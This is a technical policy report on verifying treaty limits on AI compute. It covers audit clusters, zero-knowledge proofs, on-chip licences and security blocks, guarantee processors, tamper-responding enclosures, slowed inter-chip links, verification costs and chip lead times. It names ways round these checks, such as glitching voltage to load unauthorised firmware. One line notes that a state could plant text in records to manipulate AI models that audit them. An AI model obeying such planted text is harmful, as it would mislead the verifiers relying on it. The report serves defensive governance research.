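*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes an auditing environment for replay made up of at least three small clusters inside the state's data centre, cut off from outside networks. The state, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster, and the clusters have different hardware, software and suppliers.

Optical splitters send the same data to every cluster, and each cluster runs the full audit on its own. A verdict is released only if all the clusters agree, and a disagreement leads to an investigation. Exact replay matters here too, because ordinary rounding differences between the clusters could otherwise look like sabotage.

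The trusted part of each cluster can be a small, very simple processor. It sends the heavy work to an ordinary accelerator that it doesn't trust, but withholds the result that the state declared, so the accelerator can't pass by copying it. A malicious machine can still leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Deciding whether the work was legal is a separate problem. The overview suggests using AI models to read the records, but a state could plant text in the records to manipulate those models.

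Nobody has demonstrated a full version of this environment, so it is at about TRL 2. Some parts have precedents, including the devices that arms-control researchers built to inspect warheads without revealing the warheads' design. Engineers on another project, TrustGuard, built a prototype of a small device that rechecks a processor's calculations before letting any output leave. The overview leaves basic questions open, such as how to power the clusters securely and whether every data centre needs its own set.

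### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof would let the state keep its data private. It would compute a mathematical proof that the declared model turns the declared input into the declared output, and the verifier could check this without seeing the model's weights. The overview treats this approach as "plan B" in case the technology matures.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In an early result from 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues add 986 seconds for preparing the cryptographic commitments. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Since a finished answer can go through the model in one pass, one proof should cover most of the work.

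Sampling makes the proving time more manageable. Without the preparation, 3,200 such proofs would take one A100 about 30 days, or 100 A100s about seven hours. That might be acceptable for a model of this size, but frontier models are much larger.

Progress since then is harder to judge. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkTorch, a more general system from 2025, took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In June 2026 Cankaya wrote that proofs for language models had become significantly faster, but still cited zkLLM as the example. The overview also relies on zkLLM's time and cites a survey reporting that faster hardware cuts proving times by a factor of 10 to 100. zkLLM already runs on a GPU, so faster hardware may speed it up less.

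Besides being slow, proof systems work with whole numbers, so they don't naturally reproduce an accelerator's rounding. Imitating each rounding step inside a proof is an unsolved problem and would make proofs slower still. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a state may want to keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture for an older type of network used mostly for images, but combining that with exact rounding for a large language model remains an open problem.

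## Designs that need new hardware

Reruns and proofs can reveal prohibited work only after an accelerator has done it. Chips that count their own operations and stop when they reach a treaty's limit could both reveal and prevent such work, but so far they exist mostly as designs.

O'Gara and colleagues list three parts that such a chip needs: a licence that sets how much the chip may do, a meter that measures how much it has done, and a throttle that slows or stops it when the licence runs out. Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand scheme, in which customers must buy a digital licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. But a treaty has to restrain states rather than ordinary companies like Intel's customers.

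### Reusing what existing chips contain

The quickest version would run on accelerators that companies already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a firmware update that disables an accelerator unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip must be able to verify its firmware, block a return to older firmware that lacks the lock, and keep a record of used licences even after losing power. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 can do all of this, and Petrie thinks existing chips could support the scheme within a year.

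The H100's performance counters could serve as the meter, though a weak one. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work, because they are easy to track and harder to tamper with.

Clock cycles show how long a chip ran but not how many operations it performed. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 2.5 times the rate assumed earlier for the state that declared a run on 8,000 accelerators. A verifier with only the cycle count would have to allow for up to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the cap, although the state used 8.3 × 10²⁴. A second counter would narrow the estimate, and O’Gara and colleagues say that several counters would be harder to falsify than one.

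The lock can be bypassed if the chip accepts unauthorised firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that someone with physical access can sometimes make this happen by disturbing the chip's voltage. The scheme also needs the manufacturer's help, because only the manufacturer can sign the update.

O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on licences for AI chips was at an early stage. In a related demonstration, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the company Mithril Security published open-source software for controlling how customers use an AI model. The software runs on Intel SGX, which researchers have broken several times.

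### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across a new accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential task, such as sending data left or right at a junction. It works in four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and passes it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
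2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns the signature as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its task.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so the owner gains nothing by restarting it. The random number is 128 bits long, so the owner can't realistically wait for an old number to recur and reuse its licence. The main design also stores no secret key on the chip for anyone to steal.

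An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually have to find only one weakness. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip like the H100.

The authoriser could enforce a cap by adding up the licences it issues. To keep 8,000 accelerators below 10²⁵ FLOP, it would stop issuing licences once each accelerator had received enough for 1.25 × 10²¹ operations, or about 36 days of work at the rate assumed earlier. But the licences limit each chip's total work without showing which chips worked together. A state with 16,000 accelerators, each with the same allowance, could use them all for one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier would need another way to tell one large run from several small ones.

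Petrie also suggests mixing different kinds of block, in case someone breaks the cryptography. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences the owner has seen at most half of the secret, so forging a licence means guessing about 25 bits. If the block accepts one attempt a second, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations takes about a year.

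If any route through the chip avoids the blocks, the owner could rewrite a job to use only that route, so auditors would have to check the whole layout. Ansari points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. Anyone who stole the authoriser's key could license every chip, and destroying all copies of the key would permanently disable the chips.

Petrie proposes splitting control of the key among several parties, which protects against theft. But if the United States and China both had to sign every licence, either could shut down the other's data centres within days by refusing.

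Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret $1 billion project by a non-state group and treats a state that openly attacks its chips as a more ambitious target. Random-number generators and signature circuits are standard components, but an assessment that Ansari cites found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, so the security blocks are at about TRL 2.

### A processor that checks the accelerator

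FlexHEG could distinguish one large run from several small ones. It places a guarantee processor beside each accelerator, or each group of accelerators, inside a protective enclosure. These processors would exchange encrypted, signed messages, so they could add up the work on a run spread across many accelerators without double-counting.

Each processor would compare measurements of the accelerator with the treaty's rules and sign a certificate if the work complied. The model and data could stay inside the enclosure. The processor could also accept new rules, but only if enough of the agreed parties approved them.

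What the processor can measure depends on its position. Petrie and Aarne compare these options:

| Position | What it could read | Fits existing machines? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small control processors already on the accelerator | The state of the whole chip | Yes, with new firmware | Outsiders can't easily audit a secret design |
| The accelerator's memory | The model and its training state | No | Memory makers would have to add processors |
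| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly memory | Yes, by swapping the card | It doesn't see traffic that stays inside the server |
| Server management module | Power use, and possibly memory | Yes, by swapping the module | The owner may be able to feed it false readings |
| Spare expansion slot | Possibly memory | Yes | The owner may be able to fake the memory contents |

In the most secure version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. The processor can then hold data back when a job breaks the rules, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports. They think another company might be able to build this by replacing the network card with its own, as Amazon already does in Nvidia's racks.

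Ansari notes that nobody has published how much an interlock would slow the accelerator. A modern network card handles up to 800 gigabits a second, so even a simple check would have to be very fast. Reading the memory is also difficult, because Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocks other companies' devices from it.

A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but breaking it defeats the whole mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and having them vote. This makes a backdoor less useful but might give a saboteur more ways to stop a legitimate job.

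Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. It measures from outside the accelerator, so it tests one source of evidence but not the interlock.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend building the guarantee processor on an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks firmware and protects cryptographic keys.

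Google and its partners launched OpenTitan in 2019, and in 2025 Google announced that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun commercial production of the chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chipmakers can build into their own processors. Its developers released a first full version in 2024, but a finished design is weaker evidence of readiness than a chip on sale, and outsiders can't easily tell which products contain Caliptra.

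Neither design can determine whether a training run is legal. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell accelerator. That takes roughly 10¹³ operations a second, and OpenTitan's small 32-bit core, which handles keys and signatures, is far too slow for it. OpenTitan could protect the guarantee processor's keys and firmware, but a much larger processor would have to do the checking.

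### Enclosures that respond to tampering

The kind of enclosure needed depends on what the treaty requires. If the verifier only needs reliable records of past work, an enclosure that visibly shows tampering is enough, provided inspectors can examine it in person. If the treaty restricts future work, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator before anyone could remove the lock, because otherwise a state could openly break the enclosures and use the accelerators without limits.

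*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that erases the secret keys on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor when sensors detect tampering. It can also blow many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the accelerator. The sensors work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely.

Companies already sell tamper-responding enclosures for smaller devices that protect cryptographic keys. FIPS 140, a US government standard, grades this protection from level 1 to level 4. Petrie and Aarne found four devices at level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. HashiCorp's partner listing for Private Machines describes the company's product as the first cloud-ready server to reach level 4.

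Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though someone did break an older IBM model. But the manufacturers disclose little about how the protection works, so it is hard to judge how well it would withstand an attack by a state. This secrecy is also a problem for a treaty, because China would have no reason to trust an American enclosure it couldn't examine. Engineers would also have to adapt the designs to accelerators, which give off far more heat.

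One of several sensors that could detect an intrusion is a conductive mesh in the wall, whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. The device can also derive its secret key from those properties, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without a faster sensor.

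Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and monitors them for changes caused by an inserted tool. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) applies it to a whole server. The security of the original 2022 version depended on attackers being unable to predict how their tampering would affect the signal. The 2025 paper argues that a determined attacker might build a replica and practise on it, which a state could afford to do.

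Active sensors also need power, even while the accelerator is in transit. The flexHEG memo suggests batteries, power during shipping, or a device that disables the chip if the power fails. The last option stops an attacker from waiting for the battery to run down, but a faulty battery would destroy a working accelerator. If each of 100,000 enclosures had a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a false alarm, the operator would lose about 100 of them a year.

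Researchers have tested some parts of the response separately. A 2025 conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported experiments in destroying an older Nvidia accelerator. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others failed. The mechanism had not yet been connected to a tamper sensor or certified as safe to handle and transport.

The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. According to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted for the company, the enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The advertisement was for an engineer to design and prototype the sensors, so the product was probably still in development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* cites "Happel (2026)" for tamper-proof enclosures, but the reference appears to lead to TamperSec's own website. An independent attack on a working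 enclosure would be much better evidence of how well it resists tampering.

### Slow links between groups of chips

A treaty could allow only slow links between groups of, for example, 128 accelerators, rather than count operations. Slow links hinder large training runs because the groups must keep exchanging their adjustments to the model.

At the rate assumed earlier, one such group would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP by itself. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a treaty with a lower cap would need smaller groups.

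Choosing a speed for the slow link is harder. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the adjustment to each one takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 GB. Sending that takes two seconds over an 800-gigabit-per-second link and 2.3 days at 1 MB per second.

But honest users may need more than 1 MB a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that 100,000 accelerators could send out up to 40 GB a second, because the software may wrap every token in about 200 bytes of labels. That comes to about 51 MB a second for a group of 128 accelerators, enough to complete a 200 GB exchange in 65 minutes. A state using a method like DiLoCo, which exchanges results only occasionally, could probably tolerate that delay.

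Most of this traffic is labels attached to the tokens. A token fits in four bytes, so the group could send bare tokens through the slow link and have a machine outside add the labels. The group's answers would then need only about 1 MB a second.

Operators could enforce the limit in three places:

- Outside the accelerators, inspectors could remove the fast cables and install a switch or network card with a fixed limit. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.
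- In the network card's firmware, the manufacturer could add a limit that the owner can't change. Inspectors would have to seal the card in place, because the owner could otherwise replace it.
- Inside the accelerator, the chip could encrypt its fast links and exchange keys only with chips on an approved list. O’Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links as a way to verify, and if necessary limit, the size of a cluster.

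Nvidia's newer accelerators already encrypt some of these links. The chips would also need a list of approved partners that the owner can't edit and a speed limit on links to any chip not on the list. These features could start as firmware, but a thief with one chip's key might pass another chip off as an approved partner. The external version is much closer to use, since Amodo has prototyped it on single trays.

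### The two-year estimate

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years (before November 2026), and then retrofitted to existing chips.

FlexHEG's supporters demonstrated an early prototype in the same month as the estimate, according to the newsletter article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described the devices as conceptual seven months later. The newsletter article, written around the beginning of 2026, reported that progress seemed to have stalled and that no FlexHEG project was active. Ansari's April 2026 survey found no fabricated version. Up to then, no working device that combines a guarantee processor with a tamper-responding enclosure had been publicly documented.

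The estimate assumed far more political support than FlexHEG has received, so this doesn't refute it. Programmable network cards, open security chips and certified enclosures all exist, so a well-funded team could plausibly combine them on one server in two years. The result would be at about TRL 4, while the full design is at TRL 2 or 3 today.

The same team would be much less likely to finish a device fit for a treaty in that time. "Tested" could mean that the device counts operations correctly on a bench, or that a state laboratory has tried and failed to break it. The second kind of test would require both sides to examine the design, and a red team to have enough devices to destroy some while learning how they work.

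*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that uses no newly designed chips and that engineers could, in principle, build from parts already on sale. But it needs guards and inspectors for as long as the treaty lasts, whereas a FlexHEG, if it really resisted tampering, could keep enforcing the limits after a state had expelled the inspectors.

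## What verification costs in speed, silicon and money

Guards and inspectors are a running cost, while a device that replaced them would cost money up front and might slow the accelerators down. The costs of any mechanism fall under five heads:

- Slowdown: the output that the accelerators lose because of the mechanism.
- Chip area: the extra circuits on each new chip.
- Equipment: taps, hard drives, enclosures and other parts.
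- Checking computation: the computing that goes into reruns or proofs.
- Staff and downtime: guards, inspectors, and the hours when machines stand idle.

Slowdowns, extra silicon and direct spending can be added up if each is expressed as a share of what the site cost to build. A 3 per cent slowdown counts as about 3 per cent, because the owner would need about 3 per cent more accelerators to get the same output. The total excludes the cost of developing a device, because every site that used the device would share it.

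*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that governments and companies will accept verification only if it adds less than 10 per cent to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For network taps alone, Cankaya sets a ceiling of 5 per cent, again with 1 per cent as the ideal. These figures are a researcher's guesses about what people would accept, and no government has agreed to them.

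### Slowdown from confidential computing

An accelerator in confidential-computing mode does arithmetic at full speed and loses time mainly when data enters or leaves it. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, software on the main processor encrypts the data and places it in a "bounce buffer", a staging area in ordinary memory. The accelerator then fetches the data and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

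The loss therefore depends on how much computing the accelerator does for each transfer. If encryption adds half a millisecond to each step, a job with 5-millisecond steps slows down by 10 per cent, but one with 50-millisecond steps slows down by only 1 per cent.

Measurements on Hopper fit this explanation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) compared the speed of three language models with the mode on and off, using H100s and H200s. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B (compressed to 4-bit numbers to fit on one accelerator), lost almost no speed on the H100. Longer questions and answers also reduced the loss. The H200 lost more than the H100 on the same model, perhaps because its faster memory shortens each step, so a fixed delay matters more.

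Confidential mode particularly slows switching between models, because all of a model's weights have to cross the encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which models took longer to swap in confidential mode. An auditing environment that keeps loading different saved copies of a model would probably be slowed more than a server that runs one model all day.

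In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on newer Blackwell B200s with Intel TDX, using one machine and changing only the confidential-computing settings. Inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software in its default configuration. They attribute the larger loss to settings that an operator could change.

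The slowdown has two causes. The first is a fixed delay each time the main processor gives the accelerator something to do, and handling more requests at once reduces the delay per request. The second is the encryption of traffic between accelerators, which slows a job more when they spend a larger share of their time exchanging data. Training, or running one model across many accelerators, could therefore slow by more than 3 per cent.

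Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the technology, so an independent laboratory should repeat the test. They also found that the mode doesn't change the accelerators' energy use. That would help in a treaty because a verifier could interpret power readings the same way with the mode on or off.

Hardware could eventually remove the bounce buffer by encrypting data as it crosses the link. Cankaya points out that both the processor and the accelerator must support this, and that the B200's connection lacks native support. He expects operators to get the full benefit no earlier than the Rubin generation.

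Exact recomputation may itself slow workloads, because it restricts which software the state can use. In the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader predicted that keeping every component exact through every update would throttle most workloads. After Cankaya replied that common inference software already behaves this way, the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the performance cost of DeepSeek's exact software as "supposedly minimal", which is not a measurement.

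### Half a per cent of a chip

Each of the 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari, and an H100 has 80 billion. The extra circuits therefore take up at most

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.4 billion / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

of the chip's transistors. This is probably why Petrie could promise less than 1 per cent of its area.

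Transistor count is only a rough guide to area, since wiring and random-number generators need space too. But even if the blocks took up twice as much room as their transistor count suggests, they would cover only 1 per cent of the chip. The calculation leaves out other costs, which may be larger.

One cost is design, because engineers would have to fit the blocks into thousands of places where they control something essential, without delaying the signals there. If the design work cost $100 million (an invented figure) and the manufacturer sold a million chips, it would add $100 to the cost of each chip. The factory would also have to test 10,000 blocks per chip, none of which works until it receives a licence.

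The blocks could also reduce yield, the share of chips that leave the factory in working order. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, about 1 per cent of chips would contain at least one faulty block, and throwing them all away would cost more than the extra area. The manufacturer could design the chip to tolerate a few faulty blocks, but then an attacker could also disable a few without consequences.

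A retrofit adds no chip area at all, so this head matters only for a treaty that waits for new accelerators.

### Taps, records and enclosures

Taps at the edge of a data centre are cheap because little traffic passes through them. Cankaya priced them for a site of 200,000 accelerators, allowing for 100 times as much traffic as answering users would create. Capturing all that traffic would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. This covers parts but not installation, spares or protection against tampering.

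Taps deeper inside the data centre cost more. Cankaya's parts for tapping the storage network add up to between $35,000 and $60,000 for each group of 256 accelerators, or 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the group's cost of about $12 million. An appendix to the same assessment gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent, which is closer to the total if the site also has to spend about $40,000 per group on tap-compatible optical parts. Taps on the links between groups would cost about 0.2 per cent if they sampled one ten-thousandth of the traffic, and taps on the links within a group would cost up to 1.5 per cent.

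The state also has to keep the original data behind the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 100,000 Hopper accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens a second and that every token leaves the site in about 200 bytes of text. In a year this adds up to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes

Storing all the data would take 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, or 1,260 petabytes in total (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, not counting the servers that hold them, the electricity or any backup copies.

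On the other hand, the accelerators would rarely all be working at full speed, and almost all of the stored text is labels. If the state kept only the tokens, at four bytes each, a year's records would fit on about 900 drives costing €450,000. But the state would then have to rebuild every label exactly to match the hashes.

The hashes take up less space. If the device hashed each packet separately, a year's hashes would take up 200 petabytes, and the drives to store them would cost about €3.6 million. Hashing 100 packets together, which the design already needs for secrecy, cuts the cost of the drives to about €36,000.

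The site also needs equipment to block signals carried by radio, sound or power cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes metal enclosures with jammers, sensors and power filters. It estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of Blackwell accelerators, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price at $4 million each.

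The sheet metal would cost only a few hundred dollars. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now make largely by hand and to order. The estimate rests on three weeks of research and assumes mass production, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### What recomputation adds

The cost of recomputation is a simple product:

added computing = sampled share × relative cost of replay

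If the verifier reruns 0.1 per cent of the work and each rerun takes ten times as much computing as the original, the reruns add 1 per cent (0.001 × 10) to the total computing.

Verification could take much less or much more than ten times the original computing. Checking a finished answer in a single pass takes less computing than writing it did. But the auditing environment in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has at least three clusters that each repeat the whole check. If each needed about three times the original computing, the total would be close to ten times. Cankaya's program for imitating an Nvidia GPU on ordinary processors isn't optimised for speed, and nobody has published how much computing it takes relative to the original.

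For inference, the verifier could sample far less than 0.1 per cent of requests. The draft assumes that a site of 200,000 accelerators handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a site half that size would handle 8.5 billion. Checking 0.1 per cent of those, or 8.5 million, would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting misreporting if one request in about three million were false. To have the same chance of detecting misreporting of one request in 1,000, the verifier would need only about 3,000 checks. Even if each check took ten times as much computation as the original request, together they would add less than 0.001 per cent to the site's daily inference computation.

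Small samples also reduce the number of accelerators needed for zero-knowledge proofs. The draft calculates that 100 accelerators, or 0.05 per cent of the larger site, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 accelerators, if proving time keeps growing only with the square root of model size. Nobody has tested that growth rate on a model so large, and the figures exclude the computation needed to imitate the accelerator's rounding.

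### A budget for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a treaty covers an existing site with 100,000 accelerators used to answer users' questions. The site cost $4.65 billion, based on Colossus 1's price of about $46,500 per accelerator, and the accelerators last four years. The treaty requires confidential computing and taps, so that one can back up the other. The state's software gives auditors the encryption keys they need.

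The budget uses the high end of each published range. It assumes ten guard posts staffed day and night, which takes about 50 people, plus ten inspectors, at $200,000 per person a year. It also assumes that inspectors take apart and destroy 20 accelerators a year, and that the site stops for 43 minutes once a month to wipe its memory, but not its disks. The 43 minutes is Amodo Design's estimate for a tray of Nvidia's GB200 system. The budget converts euros at $1.15. It leaves out location checks because many sites would share the servers.

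| Cost over four years | Amount | Share of site cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from confidential computing, 3% | $140 million | 3.0% | Measured on B200s by Asad and Grunseid; assumed to hold here |
| Slowdown from exact recomputation | $0 | 0% | Assumed |
| Chip area | $0 | 0% | Assumed: no new chips |
| Taps at the edge | $1 million | 0.02% | Estimated |
| Taps on the storage network | $23 million | 0.5% | Estimated |
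| Drives for one year of records | $26 million | 0.6% | Estimated; exchange rate assumed |
| Enclosures, filters and jammers | $23 million | 0.5% | Estimated |
| Recomputation, 0.1% at ten times the cost | $47 million | 1.0% | Assumed |
| Monthly memory wipe | $5 million | 0.1% | Length estimated, frequency assumed |
| Guards and inspectors | $48 million | 1.0% | Assumed |
| Destroyed accelerators | $4 million | 0.1% | Assumed |
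| Total | $317 million | 6.8% | |

The total meets the 10 per cent target with little room to spare, and is far above 1 per cent. The $4.65 billion includes the building, power supply and cooling, which Cankaya takes to be about a third of a data centre's cost. The same $317 million is just over 10 per cent of the remaining $3.1 billion of hardware.

The 1 per cent target looks achievable only if it covers equipment alone. The equipment in this budget comes to about 1.6 per cent, and storing bare tokens would bring that down to 1 per cent. Guards and inspectors cost another 1 per cent.

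Only one of the figures is based on a measurement, on a different type of accelerator. The table below therefore varies one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | New total |
|---|---|
| No confidential computing | 3.8% |
| Confidential computing costs 1% instead of 3% | 4.8% |
| Verifier reruns 0.01% of the work instead of 0.1% | 5.9% |
| State keeps four years of records instead of one | 8.5% |
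| Monthly wipe includes the disks and takes 24 hours | 10.0% |
| Inspectors destroy ten Blackwell racks a year instead of 20 accelerators | 10.2% |
| Confidential computing runs on badly configured software | 34–44% |

For a site that serves users, the slowdown has the largest effect on total cost. Every percentage point of lost speed costs about $47 million, more than 50 times the price of the edge taps. If a treaty relied on confidential computing, its budget should therefore cover engineers to configure the software at each site, since this could save hundreds of millions of dollars.

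The budget may undervalue lost speed. In an example by Cankaya, a group of 256 accelerators earns $100,000 a day. If the whole site earned money at that rate and could sell everything it produced, a 3 per cent slowdown would cost about $430 million a year in sales, three times what the budget allows for this over all four years. Unreliable taps would also reduce sales, because a group whose only tap breaks down can't serve anyone until the tap is repaired.

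Wiping the disks is also expensive. If the site stops for a day each month to do it, it loses 3.3 per cent of its output, a greater expense than all the equipment. Inspectors could unplug or remove the disks instead. They could also wipe a different random part of the site each month, but connected machines might then hide data for each other.

Destroying hardware also gets expensive quickly. MIRI suggests that taking ten racks apart could deter even well-hidden tampering, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each time. Taking apart only individual components that are cheap to replace but could easily hide tampering would cost much less.

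If the site trained models instead, recomputation could take up more of the verification budget than everything else combined. If a training run had 1,000 stretches between saved copies and a state falsified 50 of them, the verifier would have to rerun about 58 stretches, or 5.8 per cent of the run, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If three clusters each repeated that work with as much computing as it originally took, recomputation would add about 17 per cent, and the budget would rise to 23 per cent. If the state had falsified only one stretch, the clusters would need almost three times as much computing as the training run to catch it with the same confidence. Unless training can be replayed with much less computing, the parties to a treaty would have to accept a lower chance of catching small violations, or rely on other evidence such as tests of the finished model.

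Small sites cost more to verify per accelerator. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators may need almost as many guards as one with 100,000, and the number of random checks hardly depends on size. With the same 60 guards and inspectors, staff alone would cost about 10 per cent of what the smaller site cost to build. A treaty could make verification cheaper by requiring states to concentrate their accelerators in a few large sites.

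## How long it takes to put a new feature into chips

If a treaty relies on features in new accelerators, companies first have to design and make the chips, and then it takes more time for those chips to outnumber the old ones. Changing an accelerator's circuits probably takes three to four years, while changing its firmware may take less than a year.

### From architecture to volume production

Each step in designing an advanced chip can take as much labour as a major software project, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designs processors. Chipmakers rarely publish how long each step takes, and the public figures are old. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry association's 2021 account of manufacturing times, but warns that the account does not measure today's factories. The times in this table are therefore round-number assumptions for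 a large accelerator.

| Stage | Assumed length | What happens | What can still change in a security feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 9 months | Engineers choose the main blocks and how they connect | Everything |
| Logic design and checking | 12 months | They write the circuits as code and simulate them | Details inside a block |
| Physical design | 6 months | They place the transistors and wires; at tape-out, the design goes to the factory | Very little without a delay |
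| First silicon | 4 months | The factory makes the first chips | Firmware |
| Correction | 5 months | Engineers find faults, and the factory makes a corrected version | Firmware and small wiring fixes |
| Qualification | 3 months | The company and its customers test for heat, ageing and faults | Firmware |
| Volume production | 3 months | The factory builds up its output | Firmware |

The total is 42 months. Real stages overlap, and a chip that needs a second correction takes longer.

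Engineers have to settle most security features by the end of the architecture stage, when 33 months remain. A meter that counts every operation needs a connection to every unit that does arithmetic, and a guarantee processor that can hold data back has to sit where all the data passes. Moving either one after that stage would mean moving the blocks around it. Engineers could perhaps add a self-contained part, such as a block that stores keys and checks firmware, during logic design if the architects had left room for it.

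Changing a chip's circuits after tape-out is expensive. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Design Conductor*, so a company is unlikely to repeat one for a feature its customers didn't ask for.

### A new chip every year

Nvidia seems to introduce a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, as *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out. It can do this because several teams work on designs at once. If each design takes 42 months and a new one comes out every 12 months, three or four designs are in progress at any time.

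Suppose two governments agree on a feature in January 2027 and give the chipmaker a complete specification. If the architecture stage of the next design is about to end, the first chips with the feature reach volume production 33 months later, in October 2029. If that stage ended the day before, the feature has to wait a year for the following design, and the first chips with it reach volume production in October 2030. Accelerators released in 2027 and 2028 would lack the feature in either case.

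AI may shorten the design stages. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that a later version of the same agent took about 80 hours to design an accelerator for one technique used in running language models. The agent mapped the design onto an FPGA, so no chip was manufactured. If agents cut the 27 months before tape-out to three, the 15 months after tape-out would remain, for a total of 18 months. Governments would also have to trust security circuits designed by an AI system, which would probably require more checking.

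### Firmware, board, package and silicon

Many proposals don't need new accelerator circuits. The lead time depends mostly on which layer of the machine has to change.

| Layer | Example | Lead time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A lock that demands a regular licence | 3 to 6 months to develop | Petrie's rough estimate |
| Board or server | A secure processor and enclosure around existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
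| Package | A small security chip in the same casing as the accelerator | 1 to 2 years if the accelerator already has the connections | Assumed |
| Silicon | A meter or lock inside the accelerator | 2 to 5 years, including the time to spread | Scher and Thiergart |

The firmware figure comes from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), which estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. Petrie thinks the work is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to tell one kind of computation from another. But Petrie made the estimate as an outsider, without the chips' internal details.

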